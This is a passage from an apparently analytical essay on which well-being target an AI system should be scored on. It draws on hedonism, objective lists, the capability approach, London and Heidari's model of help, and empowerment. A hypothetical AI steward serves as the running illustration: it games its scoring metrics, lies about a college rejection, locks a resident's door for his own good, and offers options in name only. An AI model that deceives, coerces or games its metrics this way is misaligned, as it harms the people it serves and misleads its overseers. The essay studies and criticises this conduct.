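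A hedonist could reply that people who give this answer are confusing their disapproval of the steward with pity for the woman. Fletcher accepts that the test isn't conclusive, and suggests that knowledge may only seem to pass it. When knowledge looks good for someone, the real benefit may be that they achieved a goal or exercised a virtue. He leaves testing autonomy for later work.

### Would autonomy on the list prevent paternalism?

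If knowledge is good even for people who don't want it, a steward scored on how much people know has a reason to make them learn. Fletcher replies that something can be good for a person without anyone else being allowed to force it on them. A theory of well-being covers only what benefits people, not what others may do about it.

That works for a philosopher, who can believe a theory without imposing it on anyone, but not for the council's target, because the steward's whole task is to increase the listed goods. Unless the council adds some limit, the steward has no reason to avoid imposing them on people.

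Lists give people some protection even if they leave out autonomy. If the steward opens a shop in a resident's name and runs it at a profit, the resident has achieved nothing. Someone who never has to make up after a quarrel has less chance to become patient or forgiving. On Fletcher's list, a town where the steward finds every job and separates every pair of angry neighbours could do badly on achievement and virtue despite record satisfaction.

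Adding autonomy to the list, as Rice does, strengthens this protection. Suppose the steward makes a resident attend evening classes that raise her knowledge by 3 points and lower her autonomy by 2. The loss of autonomy now counts, but a simple total still rises by 1 point. The steward could even override people's choices for the sake of their autonomy. For example, it could confiscate a man's cigarettes because he might then live ten years longer and make more choices overall.

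Including autonomy on the list therefore adds a reason against paternalism without ruling it out. People who object to the confiscation usually think that smoking is the man's own decision, even if he would be freer overall without it. That limits how the steward may treat him, and a score for how his life turns out doesn't include such a limit. Martha Nussbaum tries to avoid the problem by listing things that people should be able to do but may decline.

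### Three ways to combine the goods

The council also needs a rule for combining its scores. Consider again the man of 75 who has spent five years behind a locked door and got used to it. In life A he scores 9 for health, 9 for happiness and 1 for autonomy. In life B he still walks by the river and cleans his own gutters, and scores 6 on each. The council could take the average of the scores for health $h$, happiness $p$ and autonomy $a$, or their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product:

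$$\text{average}=\frac{h+p+a}{3}\qquad\text{geometric mean}=\sqrt[3]{h\times p\times a}$$

It could also set a floor and reject any life that scores below 4 on anything.

| Rule | Life A (9, 9, 1) | Life B (6, 6, 6) | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.3 | 6 | A |
| Geometric mean | 4.3 | 6 | B |
| Floor of 4 | Fails | Passes | B |

In an average, a point gained in one good fully makes up for a point lost in another, however little of the other is left. If the man moves from life B to life A, he loses 5 points of autonomy and gains 6 points of health and happiness combined, so the average goes up. The council could give autonomy more weight, and the two lives would tie if it had only 1.2 times the weight of each of the other goods. But under any fixed weight, a large enough gain in health and happiness could still outweigh the loss of nearly all his autonomy, if the scales run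 high enough to allow such a gain.

With a geometric mean, equal proportional changes in scores count equally, so raising the man's autonomy from 1 to 2 would be worth as much as raising his health from 4.5 to 9. The steward therefore has most to gain by improving whatever the man has least of. But a zero on any good makes the whole score zero. A woman with advanced dementia who can no longer make any decisions would score 0 whether she was comfortable or in pain, so the steward would gain nothing by treating her pain.

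The geometric mean also needs a meaningful zero, which survey scales rarely have. Suppose the council renumbers its autonomy scale to run from 4 to 14 instead of 0 to 10. The man's autonomy is now 5 in life A and 10 in life B, and the geometric means are 7.4 and 7.1, so life A now ranks higher even though neither life has changed. Renumbering doesn't affect the average's ranking, which still puts life A ahead by a third of a point, but doubling every autonomy score would reverse that ranking while leaving the geometric mean's unchanged.

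Setting a floor assumes that nothing can make up for having too little of an important good. Fletcher leaves open whether some goods are necessary for a good life or whether enough of any one good is sufficient. A floor is the easiest of these rules to explain to residents, but it implies a large difference between 3.9 and 4. It also can't rank two lives that both pass or both fail, so the council would need another rule for those.

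Finnis would reject any attempt to combine the basic goods into one score, because he held that they are equally fundamental and that no common scale measures them all. People can choose a career or a family without such a scale, but training an AI system on a single number requires somebody to decide how the goods produce that number.

### How a steward could game each rule

If the target is an average of the goods, the steward can give up whichever good takes the most resources to produce. Cross and colleagues described this danger of trading goods off at the wrong rate.

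With a geometric mean, the steward would look for the easiest way to raise the lowest score. For the man behind the locked door, moving autonomy from 1 to 2 would raise the overall score by 26 percent. The council wants this if the score accurately measures his autonomy. But if the council counts how many decisions he makes each week, the steward can raise the score by asking him to choose between cream and beige curtains while the door stays locked.

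The order of the calculation creates another loophole. Suppose for simplicity that the council scores only health and autonomy. Half the residents have 10 for health and 2 for autonomy, and the other half have 2 and 10. If the council averages each good across the town first, both averages are 6, and so is their geometric mean. If it calculates each resident's geometric mean first, everyone scores about 4.5. A steward judged on town averages could therefore make the town look balanced while locking up the old and neglecting the health of the young.

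A floor encourages the steward to concentrate on people just below it. If the floor is 4, raising a resident from 3.9 to 4 counts as a success, but raising another from 1 to 3 doesn't. The steward could also let someone fall from 8 to 4 without penalty. English ambulance services faced a similar threshold and "corrected" response times to just under eight minutes.

A minimum autonomy score would forbid the locked door, if autonomy was scored honestly. It probably wouldn't forbid the lie about the college, because one lie in ten years, to a woman who otherwise runs her own life, might lower her score from 7 to 6.5.

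### Measuring flourishing in 22 countries

Health researchers already use such lists. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, defined flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". Harvard Chan School's *Measuring a life well lived* lists five aspects: close relationships, health of body and mind, good character, a sense of purpose, and happiness, which includes life satisfaction.

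VanderWeele chose domains that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake, according to *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025). He also uses a longer list with a sixth domain, financial and material stability, because it helps people keep the others. The two criteria partly answer two of the objections to lists. Wide agreement is a less arbitrary basis for a list than one philosopher's judgement, and few people will be indifferent to goods that nearly everyone wants.

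The Global Flourishing Study surveys more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and Hong Kong on the six domains every year. Its main index averages the answers to twelve questions, so a high score for meaning can make up for a low one for money. Laine Perfas (2026) interviewed VanderWeele about the latest results in December 2026 for *The things that money can’t buy*. Indonesia, the Philippines, Israel, Mexico and Poland scored highest overall, and Japan and Turkey lowest. People in richer countries tended to rate their lives and finances more highly, but scored lower than people in middle-income countries on relationships, meaning and concern for others.

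This supports the case for a list, because a government that looked only at life satisfaction would miss the difference. The ranking itself is less reliable, because it uses self-reports, and people in Japan may use a scale from 0 to 10 more cautiously than people in Mexico. The pattern between countries also doesn't hold between individuals within a country. VanderWeele said that more financially secure individuals tend to report both more meaning and more happiness than others in their country.

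*Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study* compares the study's first two waves, from 2023 and 2024, and finds that the freedom to pursue what is most important was among the most prominent predictors of flourishing a year later. VanderWeele said that in the newest results, the effects of freedom, hope and gratitude were largest in more developed countries.

But freedom isn't one of the six domains. The researchers treat it as something that may lead to flourishing, so a steward scored on the index would have reason to give residents freedom only while that raised their scores. If it found an easier way to raise them, the index wouldn't measure the loss of freedom.

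The finding about freedom is also uncertain. Nobody assigned some people more freedom than others, so something the researchers didn't measure could explain part of the link, and the effects varied considerably in size between countries. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62 percent of the first wave took part in the second, but only 38 percent in Indonesia and 39 percent in Mexico. It warns that dropout matters most for analyses that follow the same people over time. Statistical weights can correct for dropout, but only if the researchers measured whatever made people leave.

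### Scoring chatbots on flourishing

Hilliard and colleagues turned VanderWeele's list into a test for AI models, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Staff at Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith groups, and Valkyrie Intelligence, an AI firm, built it with contributors from Biblica, a Bible publisher. They added faith and spirituality as a seventh dimension. VanderWeele regards religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a component of it, so even people who start from the same list disagree about what belongs on it. The addition also raises the question of who should write such a list.

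The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than two-thirds have a correct answer. One asks which hormone links obesity to cancer of the womb lining, and another asks which prayer is the most important in Judaism. The rest ask for advice, for example on whether to pay off debt or save. Other AI models, told to act as experts in each dimension, grade the advice.

Each dimension has three scores out of 100: one for the factual questions, one for advice on that dimension, and one for advice on other subjects that a judge considers relevant to it. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of the three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions. For faith, OpenAI's o3 scored 74, 43 and 25, which gives

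$$\sqrt[3]{74\times43\times25}\approx43$$

Of the 28 models tested, all from mid-2025 or earlier, o3 did best with 72 overall. None reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The models averaged 81 for finances and 35 for faith.

They chose the geometric mean so that high scores couldn't mask a low one. This made little difference to o3's score, which would have been about 74 with plain averages throughout. Dropping faith from the list would have raised it to 78. But the geometric mean made a large difference to GPT-4o mini's character score. The model scored 85 and 82 for its advice but only 6 on multiple-choice questions about right and wrong, which gave it 34 instead of the 58 it would have got from a plain average.

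Guessing among the four options would have scored about 25, so a score of 6 probably reflects a problem with how the model handled the questions, or how the test parsed its answers, more than poor moral judgement. A geometric mean heavily penalises measurement errors as well as real weaknesses.

The benchmark scores a model's single answer to each question, with no further conversation, and doesn't track what happens to people who take the advice. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether people flourish would require a study over time. They also hadn't yet compared the AI judges with human ones. A model can therefore score well on health by knowing anatomy and giving advice that another model rates highly.

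The judges grade advice by answering 25 yes-or-no questions. Some would help protect a user's independence, such as whether the reply encourages introspection or acknowledges different values. But a reply also earns credit for being persuasive and for strongly encouraging the user to make decisions in line with the dimension. None of the questions covers whether the reply left the decision to the user. If a woman asks about a job abroad and the chatbot talks her into staying near her family, the reply could gain marks for relationships on this benchmark but would probably lose marks on *HumanAgencyBench*, which tests whether chatbots leave major life choices to their users.

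## Should the target be what people are able to do and be?

Scores for happiness, health or friendship measure how people's lives turn out. The capability approach, which Amartya Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, instead measures what people are able to do and be, and leaves them to choose among those things. A council that adopted it would score its steward on whether residents could find work or go out at night, not on whether they did.

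In the usual example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally malnourished, but the one who fasts has chosen not to eat. Similarly, in the town, the man of 75 stays in every evening because the steward locks his door at dusk, while his neighbour stays in because he likes the radio. If they are equally healthy and content, a score for how their lives are going will be the same for both, even though only the neighbour could choose to go out.

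### Why not just share out money?

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) asked what a society that cares about equality should equalise. He imagined a disabled man who gets half as much happiness from any given income as someone who is very easily pleased. A utilitarian maximising total happiness would give the disabled man less money, because each pound would produce more happiness for the other person. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging people's shares by "primary goods", all-purpose means such as income, rights and opportunities. On that measure, the man's disability makes no difference, even if he has to spend much of his income on a wheelchair.

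Equalising happiness would help a man who can't get about only if he was unhappy. Sen supposed that the man was cheerful by nature, and had as much happiness and as many primary goods as anyone. Sen thought he still had a claim to help, and that the claim must rest on what he was unable to do.

In the capability approach, a functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. Conversion factors determine how much functioning a person can get from a resource, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts them into three kinds. A bicycle gives someone mobility only if she can ride it (a personal factor), her society lets women cycle (a social one) and there are decent roads (an environmental one).

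The word "real" excludes freedoms that exist only in law. A woman may have the legal right to vote, but if the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport, she lacks the capability. Capabilities also have to be available together, so checking each one separately isn't enough. The encyclopedia describes a poor single parent who could take a job that feeds her children or stay at home and look after them, but can't do both.

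An AI steward can change conversion factors without taking anything from anyone. Sen credits Adam Smith with noticing that what people need to appear in public without shame depends on local custom, so the same capability costs more in a richer society. Similarly, a resident may keep her legal right to look for her own job, but once her neighbours find the steward convenient and every employer in town hires through it, a good CV and a free afternoon no longer get her an interview.

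### Well-being and agency

In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen argued that we can view a person in terms of well-being or agency, and that neither can be reduced to the other. Agency covers whatever goals a person has reason to pursue, including goals that do her no good. Someone who gives her life for a cause and succeeds has achieved a great deal as an agent, but not for her own well-being.

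Sen also distinguished achieving something from being free to achieve it. Combining the two distinctions gives four things to measure, which Pomona College's *The capabilities approach* shows in a table. Suppose a nurse in the town wants to work in a field hospital in a war zone.

| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | She is healthy and content | She could be healthy and content in several different ways |
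| Agency | She gets to the field hospital and treats the wounded | She could go if she decided to |

The town's score records well-being achievement. It may also record a little agency achievement, because the nurse might rate her life higher for having gone. It records neither kind of freedom. The posting would probably reduce her expected years of healthy life, so the steward has a reason to lose her application deliberately.

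Changing the target to well-being freedom wouldn't remove that reason. A steward could get a perfect score by offering the nurse a dozen pleasant careers at home, all better for her than the field hospital. If the council wants people to be able to pursue their own aims, including ones that are bad for them, it has to explicitly include agency freedom in the target and accept that some residents will use it in ways that lower the other numbers.

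### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and thinks a government should guarantee everyone at least a threshold level of each. The table's middle column summarises what she means by each one, and the last column gives the town's position after eight years.

| Capability | Being able to | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Live a life of normal length | Better than before |
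| Bodily health | Have good health, food and shelter | Better than before |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, safe from violence | Worse for anyone behind a locked door |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Think and create, with an education to support it | Unclear |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and feel justified anger | Unclear |
| Practical reason | Form an idea of a good life and plan one's own | The steward does most of the planning |
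| Affiliation | Live with others, and with self-respect | Fewer quarrels, and less practice at ending them |
| Other species | Live with concern for animals and nature | Worse for the man who walked by the river |
| Play | Laugh and enjoy recreation | No climbing at the quarry |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, hold property, seek work | No loans for new shops, no candidates for the council |

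Doing well on one capability doesn't make up for falling below the threshold on another, so three extra years of life can't justify locking someone in. The rule gives little guidance about people who are above the thresholds. Nussbaum leaves each country to set the thresholds.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum gave special importance to practical reason and affiliation because they organise and run through all the other capabilities. She later gave the example of people who eat well but have no part in planning what they eat. She didn't think being looked after like an infant was enough for human dignity. The steward's meal plans match her example almost exactly. On a plain list of goods, practical reason would be one entry among ten, and the steward could neglect it while doing well on nutrition. If Nussbaum is right, residents who don't plan their own food haven't fully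 secured the capability for nutrition either.

### Sen's refusal to fix a list

Sen gives many examples of important capabilities but won't draw up a definitive list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a list derived from philosophy ignores the values people may come to have and leaves no role for democracy. In his view, philosophers can offer arguments, but the people concerned should decide through public discussion and voting. He also held in 1979 that the relative importance of capabilities depends on the society.

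Nussbaum replies that freedom in general is not a useful goal. Some freedoms are trivial and others, such as the freedom to pollute, are harmful, so someone has to say which ones matter. She also treats her list as open to revision, which narrows the disagreement a good deal.

Nussbaum's position suits a steward better in one respect, because a system needs a definite target. If the council specifies only "capabilities", the steward will supply whichever are easiest to provide. But Sen objects more to who writes the list than to having one, so the residents could start with Nussbaum's ten capabilities and amend them.

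People needn't agree on exact weights. Sen recommends settling on a range and accepting that some comparisons will have no answer. Writing about national income figures, he asked why anyone should reject being "vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong". Suppose four councillors value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. A plan that gains 2 units of health and loses 3 of literacy is worth at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to each of them, so all four can vote for it. A plan that gains 1 unit of health for the same loss is worth between −0.5 and 0.4, so they will disagree. An AI steward that used the range could carry out the first plan and bring the second to a meeting. Training it on a single weight would settle the disagreement for them.

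Critics have also long complained that the capability approach is paternalistic because it can judge a happy person to be badly off. Sen replies by distinguishing between being happy and valuing something. A council that helps a cheerful woman get the education she still values does not overrule her. The charge of paternalism applies when someone rejects her considered assessment. Sen's reply doesn't cover a person whose considered assessment has itself shrunk to fit her circumstances, but Nussbaum's thresholds can help in that case in a way Sen's method can't.

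### A formal model of help

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) turned these ideas into a mathematical model of when an AI system really helps someone. They want the model to give ethicists and AI researchers precise shared terms, and don't intend developers to run it as code.

Take the young woman who applied to study engineering. Her resources are $x$, which includes money, goods and information, and $X$ is the set of resource bundles she could get hold of. Her own characteristics, such as her health and skills, are $c$. The relevant features of her society, from bus routes to social norms, are $s$. A pattern of use, $f$, is a way of putting resources to work, and $F$ contains all the patterns she could choose. Together they produce a life, which London and Heidari represent as a list of functionings, $b=f(x;s,c)$. Her freedom is the set of all the lives she could reach:

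$$Q=\{\,f(x;s,c)\;:\;x\in X,\ f\in F\,\}$$

The model then judges each life in two ways. The function $r(b)$ rates her access to basic capabilities, for which London and Heidari suggest Nussbaum's ten, and $\theta(c)$ gives the minimum for each. The minimum depends on $c$ because some people have disabilities so profound that they couldn't reach the usual level. Her real freedom is the part of $Q$ that meets every minimum:

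$$Q^*=\{\,b\in Q\;:\;r(b)\succeq\theta(c)\,\}$$

The other function, $v(b)$, rates a life by her own considered goals. It gives a separate number for each goal and no rule for trading one goal off against another. One life beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Her "maximal" lives are those in $Q$ that no other life in $Q$ beats.

London and Heidari propose two conditions that any acceptable interaction must meet. The minimum condition is that if the person had some real freedom before the interaction, $Q^*$ must not be empty afterwards. The life-plan condition is that for each of her maximal lives, she must still have a life available that is at least as good on every goal she has.

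Suppose she has two goals, a career and closeness to her family, and three lives to choose from.

| Life | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Study engineering in the city | 9 | 4 |
| Take a job near her sister | 3 | 8 |
| Take a similar job in the next town | 3 | 5 |

The job near her sister beats the one in the next town, so her two maximal lives are that job and engineering. When the steward falsely tells her that the college turned her down, it takes away information she needs to enrol, so the engineering life is no longer available to her. None of her remaining options scores 9 for career, so the lie breaks the life-plan condition. It would do so even if the job near her sister scored 10 for family, because the model doesn't allow trade-offs between her goals. Her happiness ten years later is also irrelevant, because the condition depends on the options she had before choosing.

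The lie may well meet the minimum condition, because she still has a home, good health and people who love her. But London and Heidari note that deception can push someone below the threshold for practical reason.

Meeting both conditions makes an interaction permissible at best, but doesn't make it helpful. London and Heidari count it as real assistance if the AI does either of two things. It can improve someone's access to basic capabilities, for example by finding earthquake victims in collapsed buildings. Or it can advance a person's own plans, by improving at least one of her maximal lives and leaving her something as good as each of the rest. If the steward had found the woman a cheap room near the station and a weekly train home, it might have raised the family score of the engineering life from 4 to 6, which would have counted as assistance. A smart speaker that saves her reaching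 for her phone also gives her a new option, but London and Heidari call the benefit weak unless it affects a basic capability or one of her goals.

### Telling help from its imitations

Some interference can count as assistance. London and Heidari adapt a case in which two friends are talking on an underground platform, and one of them absent-mindedly boards a train going the wrong way. The other drags him off. They think such paternalism is justified when four things are true:

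- The helper knows what the person would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly.
- The person is ignorant of some fact that would change his choice.
- There is no way to tell him in time.
- The interference costs him no more than the mistake would.

The steward's lie about the college fails this test even if it was right that the woman would be lonely, because it had months to tell her so. London and Heidari expect justified cases to be rare, partly because helpers often misjudge what other people want. The most promising cases are those people arrange for themselves, such as software that stops them from sending messages while drunk.

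The model separates five ways in which an interaction can go wrong.

| Wrong | What the more powerful party does | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Restricts someone for her own good without passing the test | The steward locks the man's door at dusk |
| Coercion | Threatens to make her worse off unless she complies, with no right to do so | A tenant must wear a tracker or lose her place on the housing list |
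| Deception | Controls what she knows, so that she picks what it prefers | The steward lies about the college |
| Exploitation | Uses her for its own or a third party's material gain | The steward steers school leavers into jobs the council wants filled cheaply |
| Domination | Has enough power to get its way whatever her own goals are | The steward decides what residents read before they vote on its contract |

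These categories overlap. The lie about the college is unjustified paternalism carried out by deception. If the steward had told the same lie to keep a low-paid worker in town, it would have been exploitation carried out by deception. London and Heidari treat paternalism and exploitation as kinds of domination, because in each a person ends up living by someone else's goals. These distinctions improve on a satisfaction score.

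The life-plan condition is very demanding when things are scarce. If two residents have each built their plans around the last riverside flat, the steward breaks the condition for one by giving the flat to the other. London and Heidari acknowledge that they offer no way to rank competing claims, but ranking them is most of a town housing office's work.

The model also takes $v$ as fixed. If the steward spent years teaching the woman not to care about engineering, the engineering life's career score would fall to 3, and the job near her sister would beat it. The steward could then close off the college without breaking the condition. The conditions also protect only lives that people can already reach, so they don't protect a 25-year-old who grew up under the steward and never had the chance to look for a job.

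### Looking for hidden assumptions

Most AI systems make much narrower decisions than how a person should live. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, suggest a way to audit such systems, using medical AI as their example. Their main question is which conversion factors the developers assumed people would have.

A widely used American algorithm predicted patients' health risks from what their care had cost. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending is a reasonable sign of illness among people who can get treatment, but people without insurance or a nearby clinic spend little however ill they are. The developers had treated everyone as having access to health care.

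Ratti and Graves also imagine a company that sends meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to pick the patients who would benefit most. The meals are useless to someone without a freezer or a microwave. If the developers leave out badly scanned records because they are hard to process, they may exclude the poorer districts those records came from. A missing blood test might mean the patient ignored medical advice, had no transport to the clinic, or was carefully testing himself at home.

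Their audit has four steps. The developers document how they built the system. Software flags each passage that bears on conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists inside the company study those passages, then meet the developers to work out changes to the design. Nobody had tried the audit on a real product when it was published, and auditors who work for the company may find it hard to stop a launch. But the audit would catch mistakes that a capability score might miss. For example, the steward could record that every resident is able to see a doctor because the booking app is open to everyone, when some of the oldest residents have never owned a phone.

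### Can anyone measure freedom?

If capabilities are to be the target, the council needs to measure how much freedom a resident has. The obvious measure is the number of options open to her. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that three mild-looking assumptions lead to this measure. The first is that all menus with a single option offer equal freedom, since none offers a choice. The second is that a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

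Take four jobs. The menus {baker} and {driver} tie, so adding "cleaner" to both makes {baker, cleaner} tie with {driver, cleaner}. The menus {cleaner} and {guard} also tie, so adding "driver" to both makes {driver, cleaner} tie with {driver, guard}. It follows that {baker, cleaner} ties with {driver, guard}, although they have no job in common. The same reasoning works for menus of any size, and the result is

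$$A\succeq B\iff |A|\geq|B|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of options in menu $A$. So three jobs that a resident would hate give her more freedom than two she would love. A steward scored this way could offer everybody forty nearly identical flats.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves had doubts about the assumption on adding options. A red bus adds a lot to a menu that contains only a train, but very little to one that contains only a blue bus. Repairing the assumption requires judging how much the options differ, which can't be done by counting them.

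The council could go to the other extreme and value a menu by its best option alone. Then locking the neighbour's door would count as no loss to him, because he always preferred the radio. Fasting would also count the same as starving, since the person who fasts has taken the option he thinks best.

Sen's view lies between these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why he doesn't just count options. A tenth brand of washing powder matters less than a vote, and eradicating malaria from a region makes people freer even though it gives them no additional options. Sen cares whether people can live in ways they have reason to value. But a steward could use the malaria argument to defend closing the quarry, claiming that it had only removed a danger. The cases differ because the teenagers wanted to climb, while nobody wanted malaria. The steward has to consult the teenagers' values,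 not its own, to see that difference.

London and Heidari don't put a number on $Q$, citing the economist Robert Sugden's argument that opportunity can't be measured. They ask only whether the lives that matter most to a person remain possible. This mostly works, but not for the man with the radio. If going out serves none of his goals, locking his door meets the life-plan condition. Only the minimum condition can rule this out, and only if the council sets the threshold for bodily integrity high enough to require an unlocked door.

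### Options nobody takes

Clinic records and surveys show what people do, but not what they could have done instead. For example, the council knows that residents accept the jobs the steward picks, but it doesn't know whether they could refuse.

Patterns across many people give some evidence. Suppose the steward places 1,000 residents in jobs this year and nobody refuses. If each had even a 1 percent chance of wanting to refuse, independently of the others, the chance of no refusals at all would be

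$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. Either the steward is astonishingly good at choosing jobs, or people can't refuse or don't know that they can. The council could find out by sending volunteers to turn down a job or apply for a shop loan, as investigators sometimes pose as tenants to uncover discrimination by landlords. These checks help most while the steward can't identify the volunteers.

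A steward under pressure to supply options could supply them in name only. It could let residents refuse a job by completing a form fourteen screens deep. It could tell each of the 20,000 residents that she is free to apply to a college with 100 places, and report that 20,000 people have access to higher education. Defenders of the approach can fairly say that neither is real freedom by their own definition, but the steward's score depends on what the council actually counts. A better measure would track how many of the people who try to use an option succeed. If 50 residents set out to find their own jobs and 10 succeed, the capability is much weaker than one would assume from the form.

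Measuring capabilities properly takes far more information than a satisfaction survey does, and some of it is intrusive. To judge what a resident could do, a steward would want to know about her health, savings and confidence, and who would help her in a crisis. A town that values independence might prefer a rougher measure.

### People who need more than options

A six-year-old has to learn to read, whether or not she feels like it, or as an adult she won't be able to choose whether to read. Nussbaum accepts that for children the aim should often be functioning itself, rather than just the freedom to achieve it, which is why she supports compulsory schooling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that some promotion of functionings may be unavoidable in politics generally.

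Patients who can't decide for themselves need something similar. A woman with advanced dementia needs to be out of pain, and gains little from being offered a choice of painkillers. London and Heidari restrict their model to competent adults, but for these cases they point to a long-standing legal standard that asks a proxy to choose what the patient would have chosen, given the goals and values she expressed earlier. This bases the decision on her own values, but it can be hard for a proxy to know what she would have wanted, and harder for a steward that has made her decisions for years and seldom heard her disagree.

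These exceptions are easy to widen. A steward that is allowed to secure functionings for people who can't choose has an incentive to classify more people as unable to choose, since it can then raise its scores directly. The council would need someone other than the steward to judge who can't choose.

Ordinary adults raise a less familiar difficulty, because abilities depend on use. London and Heidari point out that a repeated pattern of use changes a person's characteristics, $c$, as when practice makes someone a reader. They treat $c$ as fixed during any one interaction and leave the longer run aside, but an AI steward does most of its work over the longer run. A resident who could cook, budget and find a flat in the first year may be unable to do any of these by the eighth, even though every option is still on her phone. The students who practised with unrestricted GPT-4 and then did worse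 in the exam showed a small version of this in a single course.

So the council can't fully separate being able to do something from sometimes doing it. It could have the steward regularly hand some tasks back, as airlines have pilots land by hand to keep in practice, but residents who were glad to stop doing their household accounts might resent having to do them again. Or the steward could warn people which skills they were losing and teach anyone who asked, which would leave the choice with them, though some would let the skill lapse.

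## Can an AI be built to preserve people's power to act?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) criticise the common view that an AI is safe if it does what people intend. They argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that what people intend depends partly on what the AI has recommended to them and made easy, so they could lose most of their power to act while it did exactly as they wished. On this view, the council couldn't keep residents in charge just by having the steward do only what they ask, even though it would then plan nobody's meals and close no quarry unless people wanted it to.

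People might not notice losing their power to act. Mitelut and colleagues see no reason to think that evolution equipped people to detect such a loss. An AI that learns from approval looks for solutions people will accept, and those are easier to find when people's goals are few and predictable.

They illustrate the argument with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally good on average. In one, her values drift at random, and she keeps choosing all four about equally often. They then add an AI that recommends whichever option it estimates she values most, and each recommendation makes that option slightly more attractive to her. The nudge is one two-hundredth the size of the random drift, yet after 10,000 choices she almost always picks the same option, because the nudges add up in one direction while the random changes largely cancel out.

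The simulated AI never lies and has no aims of its own. But the result depends on assuming that recommendations make things more attractive and that nothing counteracts this effect. Real people get bored and have friends with different tastes, so the simulation shows how options could disappear but not how fast this would happen.

Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to score agency separately from approval. The AI would choose the action with the highest value of

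$$\text{expected approval}+\sum_i u_i\,f(g_i)$$

where $f(g_i)$ is the value that goal $g_i$ will still have for the person, given her chances of achieving it. The factor $u_i$ is 1 unless the action lowers that value, in which case it is a penalty. The penalty is meant to stop a big gain on one goal from excusing the loss of another. As written, it doesn't quite do so, because it multiplies whatever value the goal has left. A goal that falls to zero therefore incurs no penalty at all, and penalising the amount lost would work better. The researchers also accept that nobody could calculate $f$ for everyone's goals, and suggest checking an AI's actions against basic human rights instead.

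### Power measured in bits

An older measure of power needs no list of goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed it in 2005 as a drive that could serve any animal or robot. They noticed that sugar helps a bacterium, rank helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person for a similar reason, which is that each brings more options. They defined empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions could carry about what its sensors later detect:

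$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions and $S$ is the sensor reading afterwards. The mutual information, $I$, is the number of bits someone would learn about the actions from the reading alone. Taking the maximum over every way of choosing actions, $p(a)$, makes this a measure of what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

Consider a resident who can ask the steward for any of four flats.

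| What the steward does | Her empowerment |
|---|---|
| Gives her the flat she asks for | 2 bits |
| Notices only whether she asked for the north or south side, and gives her a fixed flat there | 1 bit |
| Gives her the same flat whatever she asks for | 0 bits |
| Picks a flat at random | 0 bits |
| Always gives her a different flat from the one she asked for, by a fixed rule that never sends two requests to the same flat | 2 bits |

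Errors reduce the figure gradually. If there were only two flats and the steward mixed up one request in ten, she would have 0.53 bits instead of 1.

This measure correctly gives no credit for fake controls. A slider labelled "quieter street" that is connected to nothing gives residents zero bits of influence over the noise, however much control they feel. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that empowerment covers both control and the ability to sense it, so a complaint also adds nothing to a resident's empowerment if it changes a policy she never hears about.

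But empowerment doesn't measure whether control is useful. Klyubin and colleagues gave the example of a creature living in total darkness that can produce a flash that it can see. The flash adds to its empowerment even if it does the creature no good. Similarly, the steward that always hands over the wrong flat scores as well as the obedient one. A resident who worked out the rule could get the flat she wanted by asking for another, but most people would conclude that asking was pointless.

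### An assistant that stops at decisions

An AI can also try to raise someone else's empowerment, which lets it help without guessing what the person wants. Du and colleagues tried this in 2020 by simulating random actions, and Myers and colleagues found an easier-to-learn version in 2024. Both methods worked mainly in simple grid worlds and video games. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code.

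They reasoned that typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over what comes next, so an assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To build training examples, they cut programs off at random points and had a language model estimate how likely each continuation was. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, which was one in sixteen (about 0.06) for the assistant in their user study. If the next three words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their total probability is about 0.5, and the assistant learns to write them. If the fourth has a probability of 0.1, the total drops to about 0.05, and the assistant learns to stop before that word.

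Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an ordinary one, and 78 percent said they would enjoy using the empowering one more. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the ordinary assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. In a separate test with an AI playing the programmer, an assistant trained with this method nearly tripled the share of problems solved compared with one trained in a more standard way.

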